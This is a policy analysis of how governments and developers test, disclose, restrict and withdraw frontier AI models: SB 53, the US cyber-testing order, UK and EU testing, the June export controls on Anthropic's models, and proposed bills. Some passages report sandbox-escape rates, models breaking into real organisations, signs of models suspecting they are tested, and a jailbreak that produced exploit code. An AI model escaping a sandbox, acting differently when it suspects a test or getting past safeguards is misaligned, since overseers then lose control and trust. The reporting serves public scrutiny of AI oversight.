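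Staff are best placed to catch false statements in release documents before launch, because they see drafts. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. An employee who knows that a statement in the model card is false can tell a manager or the Attorney General before the model is released. Officials can also compare a report with the company's framework, and rivals can point out weak tests.

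Customers may push developers to loosen safeguards. They notice a blocked request at once, but few of them can judge a claim about biological weapons, so they are more likely to complain about too many safeguards than too few. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and fewer mistaken blocks are an improvement.

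One objection is that a report published on launch day comes too late. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi disputed Anthropic's conclusion in the November card that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. One test for that threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argued that, after this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently place itself below the threshold.

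METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though thezvi considers it reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. The central estimate of 1.9 does not show that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, but the range reaches 3, which leaves little reason to be confident that it stayed below. Mythos 5.2 was already on sale when thezvi read the card.

The risk from a company's own use of a model can begin before launch day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the models helped its engineers with otherwise infeasible software migrations before release. Delaying the sale would not have slowed that work, and California covers internal use mainly through summaries that the public cannot read.

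Defenders of disclosure can reply that it influences companies before they publish. A company that knows experts will read its card, and that a misleading statement could bring a penalty, has a reason to run a missing test or fix a weak safeguard first. Criticism of one card can also influence the next release, because companies release models often. Anthropic, for example, published cards on 1 September and 22 September and released another model on 9 November.

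Anthropic's results on escaping from a sandbox, a closed test environment, fit this reply. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Publishing such results makes it embarrassing for a company to report worse ones later. But Anthropic had a stronger reason to improve, since its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 than in that of earlier models, which Anthropic says makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

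The reply is reasonable for models that stay on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still restrict access after a critic finds a mistake. Our hypothetical developer loses that option on 14 April, when it publishes the weights.

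## Government testing before release

Model Reports and transparency reports are based on tests that the developer ran or arranged. A government that wants its own evidence has to test the model, and only the developer can give it access before release. President Trump asked developers for that access in an executive order of 2 June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute already had pre-release access to many models under voluntary agreements, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to bringing in independent testers. The testers cannot themselves stop a release under any of these arrangements.

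### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for sharing models. The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The label depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not get it if it was poor at hacking.

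Because the test is secret, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies, as it can work out whether a model will exceed the EU's or California's compute threshold. The framework therefore lets the developer ask the government about a model still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

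Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although journalists often write that they end at public release. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections finishes training on 1 February 2027 and plans to give its first partners access on 1 March, 28 days later. If it gave the government the full 30 days from the end of training, the partners would wait until 3 March. Officials would have had the model for six weeks by the time the API opened to everyone on 15 March.

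Thirty days is a maximum, so a single day of access would also satisfy the order. The order does not require the developer to wait for results or fix what the testers find. But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that developers consider whether their release timelines should allow for the full period.

The government can benefit from early access to a model even if the developer changes nothing. A model that finds unknown flaws in a hardened browser can probably find them in government software too, and agencies that get it first can repair their systems before others have it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays reporting by Politico, says a senior US official gave roughly this reason in September. On this view, officials do not need to judge whether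 the release is safe.

An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Like the signed order, the May draft ruled out licensing, according to a comparison by Tech Policy Press, though some officials had publicly likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold.

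### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House briefed those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the administration had no plan to publish it.

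Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The order makes no exception for open models. If the sources are right, the framework excludes open releases, the only kind that a developer cannot reverse. It is also unclear how officials would treat our hypothetical developer, which sells access to a closed model in March and publishes the weights in April.

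OpenAI is the best-known participant. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework does not require the government or developers to publish the results or say whether a review took place. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before releasing it, but it is not publicly known whether the government's tests prompted any of that work.

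California may require slightly more openness than the federal government does. It requires large developers to summarise the role of outside evaluators in their transparency reports, and a federal agency arguably counts as an outside evaluator. Developers could still redact details to protect national security.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, refused to release any of it. It did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

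The most detailed account of the refusal comes from a little-known site. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority;
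- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argued that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It also said it had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

There are good reasons to keep parts of the scheme secret. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn what the agency looks for. Customer lists are commercially sensitive. But these reasons do not obviously apply to the procedure, such as how long a review takes or what happens after a worrying result. The EU has published such details in its Code of Practice while keeping most Model Reports confidential.

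The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Its elections specialist Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right made a similar request. The secrecy also affects competition. The largest developers have read the framework and could comment on it, while Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

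The White House announced dates on 3 December for a separate voluntary accord, under which six companies will hire outside auditors and set up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. As CNA reported it, the announcement did not include the testing framework.

### Can a company refuse?

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer who releases a model without contacting the government therefore does not violate the order.

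Section 5 limits this protection. It preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's control of exports. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an official threatened a developer for declining a review, the developer could not sue under section 3(c) and would have to show that the threat violated some other law.

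A company may also have practical reasons not to refuse testing. The federal government is a large customer, and it has used that position against an AI company before. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the dispute as retaliation for the limits Anthropic placed on the use of its technology. In June, a Commerce Department directive also led Anthropic to withdraw access to two of its models. Any developer deciding whether to cooperate would know about both episodes.

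Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, suggests that participation in the framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and public criticism. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly warns that the review windows and partner lists could become something the government expects of everyone.

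OpenAI's conduct in late June gives this view some support. The administration asked the company to limit the release of its next model, more than a month before the framework was ready. OpenAI planned a limited rollout, and Altman wrote to employees that it had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked without any known legal order. It may have had reasons other than fear of punishment, since it had been working with the administration on the release for some time and may have shared some of the government's security concerns.

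White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry" in a statement to the New York Times, quoted by IAPP. Critics doubt that this collaboration will stay free of politics. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, raised the risk of "weaponization", Tom's Hardware reports. For example, officials who help choose a developer's early customers could favour companies that agree with them.

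Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, goes further and says that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The evidence does not support that description of the framework, since officials are not publicly known to have used it to refuse a release. His argument that the government is choosing customers is stronger. If Bot Mutiny describes the 28 messages correctly, officials were clearing individual partners from 25 June, well before they finished the framework.

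The best evidence that companies can refuse a government review would be a developer that declined one, released its model and suffered no consequences. Outsiders cannot look for such a developer while participation is secret.

On the day of the order, OpenAI called for a law requiring the Commerce Department's testing centre to test the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder attributes this partly to concern about safety and partly to business interest, since large, well-funded companies could bear the cost of mandatory reviews more easily. Such a law could also give developers protections they lack when the government makes an informal request, such as a deadline for the government's answer, a list of the grounds for an objection and a right to appeal.

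### How government tests fit with company frameworks

Developers were using government testers before the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after public release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The agreements were not legally binding. The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit models for review.

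OpenAI and Anthropic already use outside testers in their release processes, so their executives can consider a government test result as further evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

However, those executives also have to judge the company's safeguards, which the NSA's benchmark doesn't measure. A benchmark score may show that the model can break into a network, but not whether the company's monitoring would stop a customer from using it to do so. The government and the company may also set different thresholds. A model could reach OpenAI's High level without becoming a covered frontier model, or get the NSA's label without reaching OpenAI's Critical level.

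CAISI has a broader remit than cybersecurity, but it is poorly equipped to fill these gaps. A November Associated Press story, republished by Head Topics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people quoted in the story fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more money and influence. Outsiders will have trouble telling who is right if the centre publishes nothing.

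### The dispute over first access

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and major developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra before release, but it had not received Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released that model to approved partners on 1 September 2026. This was the first time it had missed testing an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access.

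Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Politico quoted a senior US official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

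That claim is compatible with the British tests of Astra if the Americans had tested it first, because the reported request concerned the order of testing and did not permanently bar the UK. Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain, because the institute had no access even when the model was released. Anthropic may have been following the request, but it had also limited the model to US organisations, so other foreign bodies had no access either.

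On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, presents this as a reversal by Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* is more cautious. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list every model, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Neither article makes clear whether the US gave up its claim to test first or only agreed to let the British test afterwards. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

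The dispute matters for release decisions because a company loses outside evidence when a tester loses access. Narayan said the institute also tests safeguards, which the NSA's benchmark apparently does not measure. A developer that can't use the institute before release can hire private testers, but few are likely to match its funding or its access to classified knowledge about cyberattacks.

### Independent evaluators under the EU's Code

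The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to finish a risk assessment before placing a model on the market. As part of that assessment, both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The company chooses them, and they can be private organisations.

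The Code lets a company do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when, for a particular risk, the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, such as an earlier one that has been through the full assessment. A successor that is much better at hacking should not qualify for this exception on cyberattacks. The second is when the company searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that relies on this second exception must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

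| | US order | UK agreements | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Federal agencies | AI Security Institute | Independent evaluators that the company chooses |
| Subject | Cyber capability | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | Each systemic risk |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before deployment | Before the model goes on the EU market |
| Obligation | None in the order | Voluntary | A commitment for signatories, with two exceptions |
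| Effect on release | The developer decides | The developer decides | The company decides, and must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |

The Code's rule covers more dangers than the American scheme, and it applies to signatories whether or not officials ask for a test. Its weakness is that the company selects the evaluators and usually pays them, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Government testers don't rely on fees, but they can test a model only if the developer is willing to hand it over.

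An American developer can in principle satisfy both the US government and the Code, because independent evaluators need not be European. But the timing could still cause trouble. The US order does not define "trusted partners", and officials have treated the British institute as a partner that must wait. If they treated private evaluators the same way, the hypothetical developer could not give those evaluators the model until 3 March, and would have to delay its German partner's access until they had finished.

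## Powers to block, restrict or withdraw a model

Officials who test a model, or read a company's report on it, may conclude that the developer should not release it. Their options then depend on which of four kinds of legal power they have. Under a licensing system, the developer cannot release a model until an official approves it, as with new medicines. Under a system of court suspension, the developer can release a model without approval, but officials can ask a judge to stop it. If officials can issue administrative orders, they can restrict or recall a model themselves, and the developer must comply even while it appeals. The fourth kind of power is indirect, where officials restrict a model by using a law written for another purpose, such as export control.

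These powers differ mainly in whether a model is available while the developer and the government dispute its release. Under a licensing system, the developer can't release the model until officials approve it. If officials need a court order, customers can keep using the model until a judge grants one. With an administrative order, officials can withdraw the model first, and the developer can contest the decision afterward.

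None of the EU, California, New York or US federal rules covered so far requires a licence, and the executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The European Commission can order restrictions on models under the AI Act. The US Commerce Department used export controls to take two models offline in June 2026, and members of Congress have since proposed a more explicit power.

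### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, wherever they are headquartered. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) summarises the new powers as evaluating models before release, restricting access to them and fining their providers. The Act sets a different test for using each power.

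Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is not enough. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult a board of member-state representatives, but it does not have to show that the model is dangerous. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, but it must give its reasons and legal basis.

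Article 93 lets the Commission request changes from a provider where they are "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, but Article 93 does not repeat that test for these steps. Even so, a court would be unlikely to let the Commission request a recall on weaker evidence than it needs to request safeguards. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably have to show a serious risk and explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

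Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one of these measures, even though the Act calls them requests. It can also fine a provider for breaking the Act's other rules or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. For our hypothetical developer, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be about $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

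Suppose the AI Office receives that developer's full Model Report on 22 March 2027 and doubts the filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. It asks for access, tests the filter and gets past it. It can then open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer to fix the filter, and the Commission can make the offer binding. If the developer refuses, the Commission can request the fix or a restriction. But the developer plans to publish the model's weights on 14 April, and a recall after that would come too late, so officials have 23 days for all of these steps.

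A developer that has met its other duties can lawfully release a model without the Commission's approval and without waiting for an evaluation, so this is not a licensing system. To intervene, the Commission has to find a problem and be ready to defend its decision in court. Still, a company that hears serious objections from the AI Office shortly before a launch has a good reason to delay, since a recall would hurt it more than a postponement.

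### How export controls took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and limited Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from letting any foreign national use either model without a licence, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real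 time and so had shut down both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Commerce did not give details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the suspension ended, gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit.

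Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic also argued more generally that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop essentially all new releases.

#### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented because Commerce was targeting the mere use of a model. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible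 for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, questions the letter's legal basis. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from all countries and did not explain which military uses the models served. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that a person who uses a model receives an export.

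Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who works directly with a model's weights probably does receive the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access.

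The government could reply that access does give the technology away, because a foreign company can copy a model by distillation, as Anthropic has often warned. But the export rules do not treat every chance of reconstruction as a release. The rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. The Commerce Department could also have put the models on its list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have added an entry for model weights, but the department rescinded it under Trump in May 2025.

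Despite these doubts, Anthropic complied with the June order, which carried criminal penalties, while objecting to it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. Officials can therefore take a model offline for weeks on a doubtful legal theory if the developer is unwilling to risk prosecution to test that theory.

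#### The conditions for lifting the controls

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department had also reassessed the risk of diversion, in which a product reaches someone not allowed to have it, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.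 Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials expanded early access to its most important models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for government tests. Anthropic says some of this builds on earlier cooperation. Such access is officially voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated while its newest models were offline. OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic when officials asked it, in the same weeks, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

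The government may use export controls in this way again. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, has said the government would probably impose them on a company that does not "cooperate". If that account is accurate, the government could restrict a model because of the company's conduct, even if the model was no more dangerous than competitors' models.

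#### What Anthropic had concluded about the same models

Anthropic had assessed the risk differently only days before the order. It considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so it limited Mythos to trusted partners. It considered Fable safe enough for the public because its safeguards made the risk comparable to that of models already on sale. Outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had worked with Anthropic's staff for thousands of hours to break those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrower ones.

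Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was little help in judging the Amazon report because the policy no longer covered cyber operations. The company's SB 53 compliance framework did cover them, but Anthropic and officials had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed a shared scale for jailbreaks. It would score each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work. Such a scale would not have bound Commerce, but it would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about.

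### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, three weeks after Anthropic restored Fable, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), written with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce an explicit power to stop a model, with time limits and a right to a hearing. It would also place duties on developers in three tiers. Each tier would have all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

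| Tier | Who is covered | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at deployment; report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual compliance audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
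| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment at least every six months by an independent organisation that Commerce has licensed |

These tiers would include some companies that California's revenue threshold leaves out. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years would need a safety framework under the bill, but not under SB 53.

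A large developer also could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without keeping a current disclosure statement on file and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but as in New York, the statement would contain only basic company details, and the developer would not have to wait for approval.

#### The emergency power

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The Secretary could tailor the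 order, for instance by allowing API access but forbidding publication of the weights.

The procedure would have four stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
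3. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal, for up to 90 days, requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

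The bill would have protected Anthropic better than export law did. Commerce would have had to state a basis for its order, offer a hearing and notify Congress within three days. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the order would also have been hard to justify, because under the bill, a model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available.

However, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. If a developer requested a hearing the day after receiving an order, the Secretary could take until day 31 to decide, and the order could last until day 38. The suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under the bill a similar suspension could begin and end without a judge reviewing the evidence.

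The bill would also forbid federal officials, including the President, from using any other power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop them. But this protection depends on the government's reason for acting. In June, Commerce cited military-intelligence uses, and it later referred to diversion. It could cite those reasons again and argue that the new law did not apply. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the government's real reason.

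*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would leave stricter state laws in force and require more incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The summary mentions no change to the emergency power. Democrats won control of both houses that month, so Trahan may need less Republican support in the new Congress, though she would have to reintroduce the bill there if the outgoing Congress does not pass it.

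### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could suspend the model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

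The level of harm is almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the reported list of causes is shorter and leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Customers would also keep the model until Commerce persuaded a judge to suspend it, though American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

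Anthropic would benefit from limits on a power that the government had used against it four months earlier. But the draft also fits what the company wrote on the night of the suspension, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. A spokesperson likewise described the draft in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* as a way for the government to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

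| | EU, Article 93 | June 2026 export controls | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| What officials must show | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No set level of danger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold |
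| Access during a dispute | The provider must comply with a request or risk a fine | Stopped at once | Stopped when the developer receives the order | Continues until the judge rules |
| Time limit | None in the article | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not reported |

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, has also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The article doesn't give the bill's terms, so it is unclear whether the bill would let officials stop a release.

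### When is a risk imminent?

Officials can most easily call a danger imminent when they know that a particular person is about to act, but the danger of a model often depends on users nobody has identified. Suppose our hypothetical developer's model can help an intruder shut down hospital software across a whole country. The developer plans to publish the weights on 14 April and expects a million people to download them. If each of them has a 1 in 100 million chance of using the model for a billion-dollar attack within a year, the chance of at least one such attack is about 1% over the year but only about 0.02% in any given week.

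If "imminent" means that the harm itself must be close, officials could not block this release, because they could not name an attacker or a date and the attack would probably not happen that year. Yet many people would consider a 1% chance of such an attack too great a risk for one company to take by publishing a model's weights.

The FRONTIER Act might allow officials to act, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm would only come next year. But on this reading, "imminent" would add very little, since almost any catastrophic risk from a model already in use is present. The developer would argue that Congress must have meant something more, and a court might agree. If the text of Anthropic's draft resembles the press reports, it would probably be harder to use against the release, because a judge could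 read "foreseeable, imminent risk" as requiring evidence of an approaching attack.

It would make more sense to judge imminence by when officials lose their last chance to prevent the harm. They can wait for signs of misuse while the model is available only through an API, but publishing the weights is irreversible. Under this test, the danger would become imminent shortly before publication, even though any attack might be months away. The Secretary could then forbid publication while leaving the API open, but would have to justify the restriction again every 90 days.

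Both American proposals would still leave a gap for models whose risk is too great to justify but does not meet the threshold for stopping them. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would judge whether the expected benefits of the largest developers' models outweigh their catastrophic risk. If they found a model's risk too great but not imminent, they would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do. The bill does not clearly let anyone take the model off the market based on that finding.

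### How high the bar should be

The events of June support a demanding standard. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access, along with American security professionals who could have used it to defend their systems. If Anthropic's account is right, the public gained little except a filter against something that weaker models could already do. Officials may also be biased towards caution, because the public would blame them for an attack they failed to prevent but would hardly notice the benefits it lost when they delayed a product.

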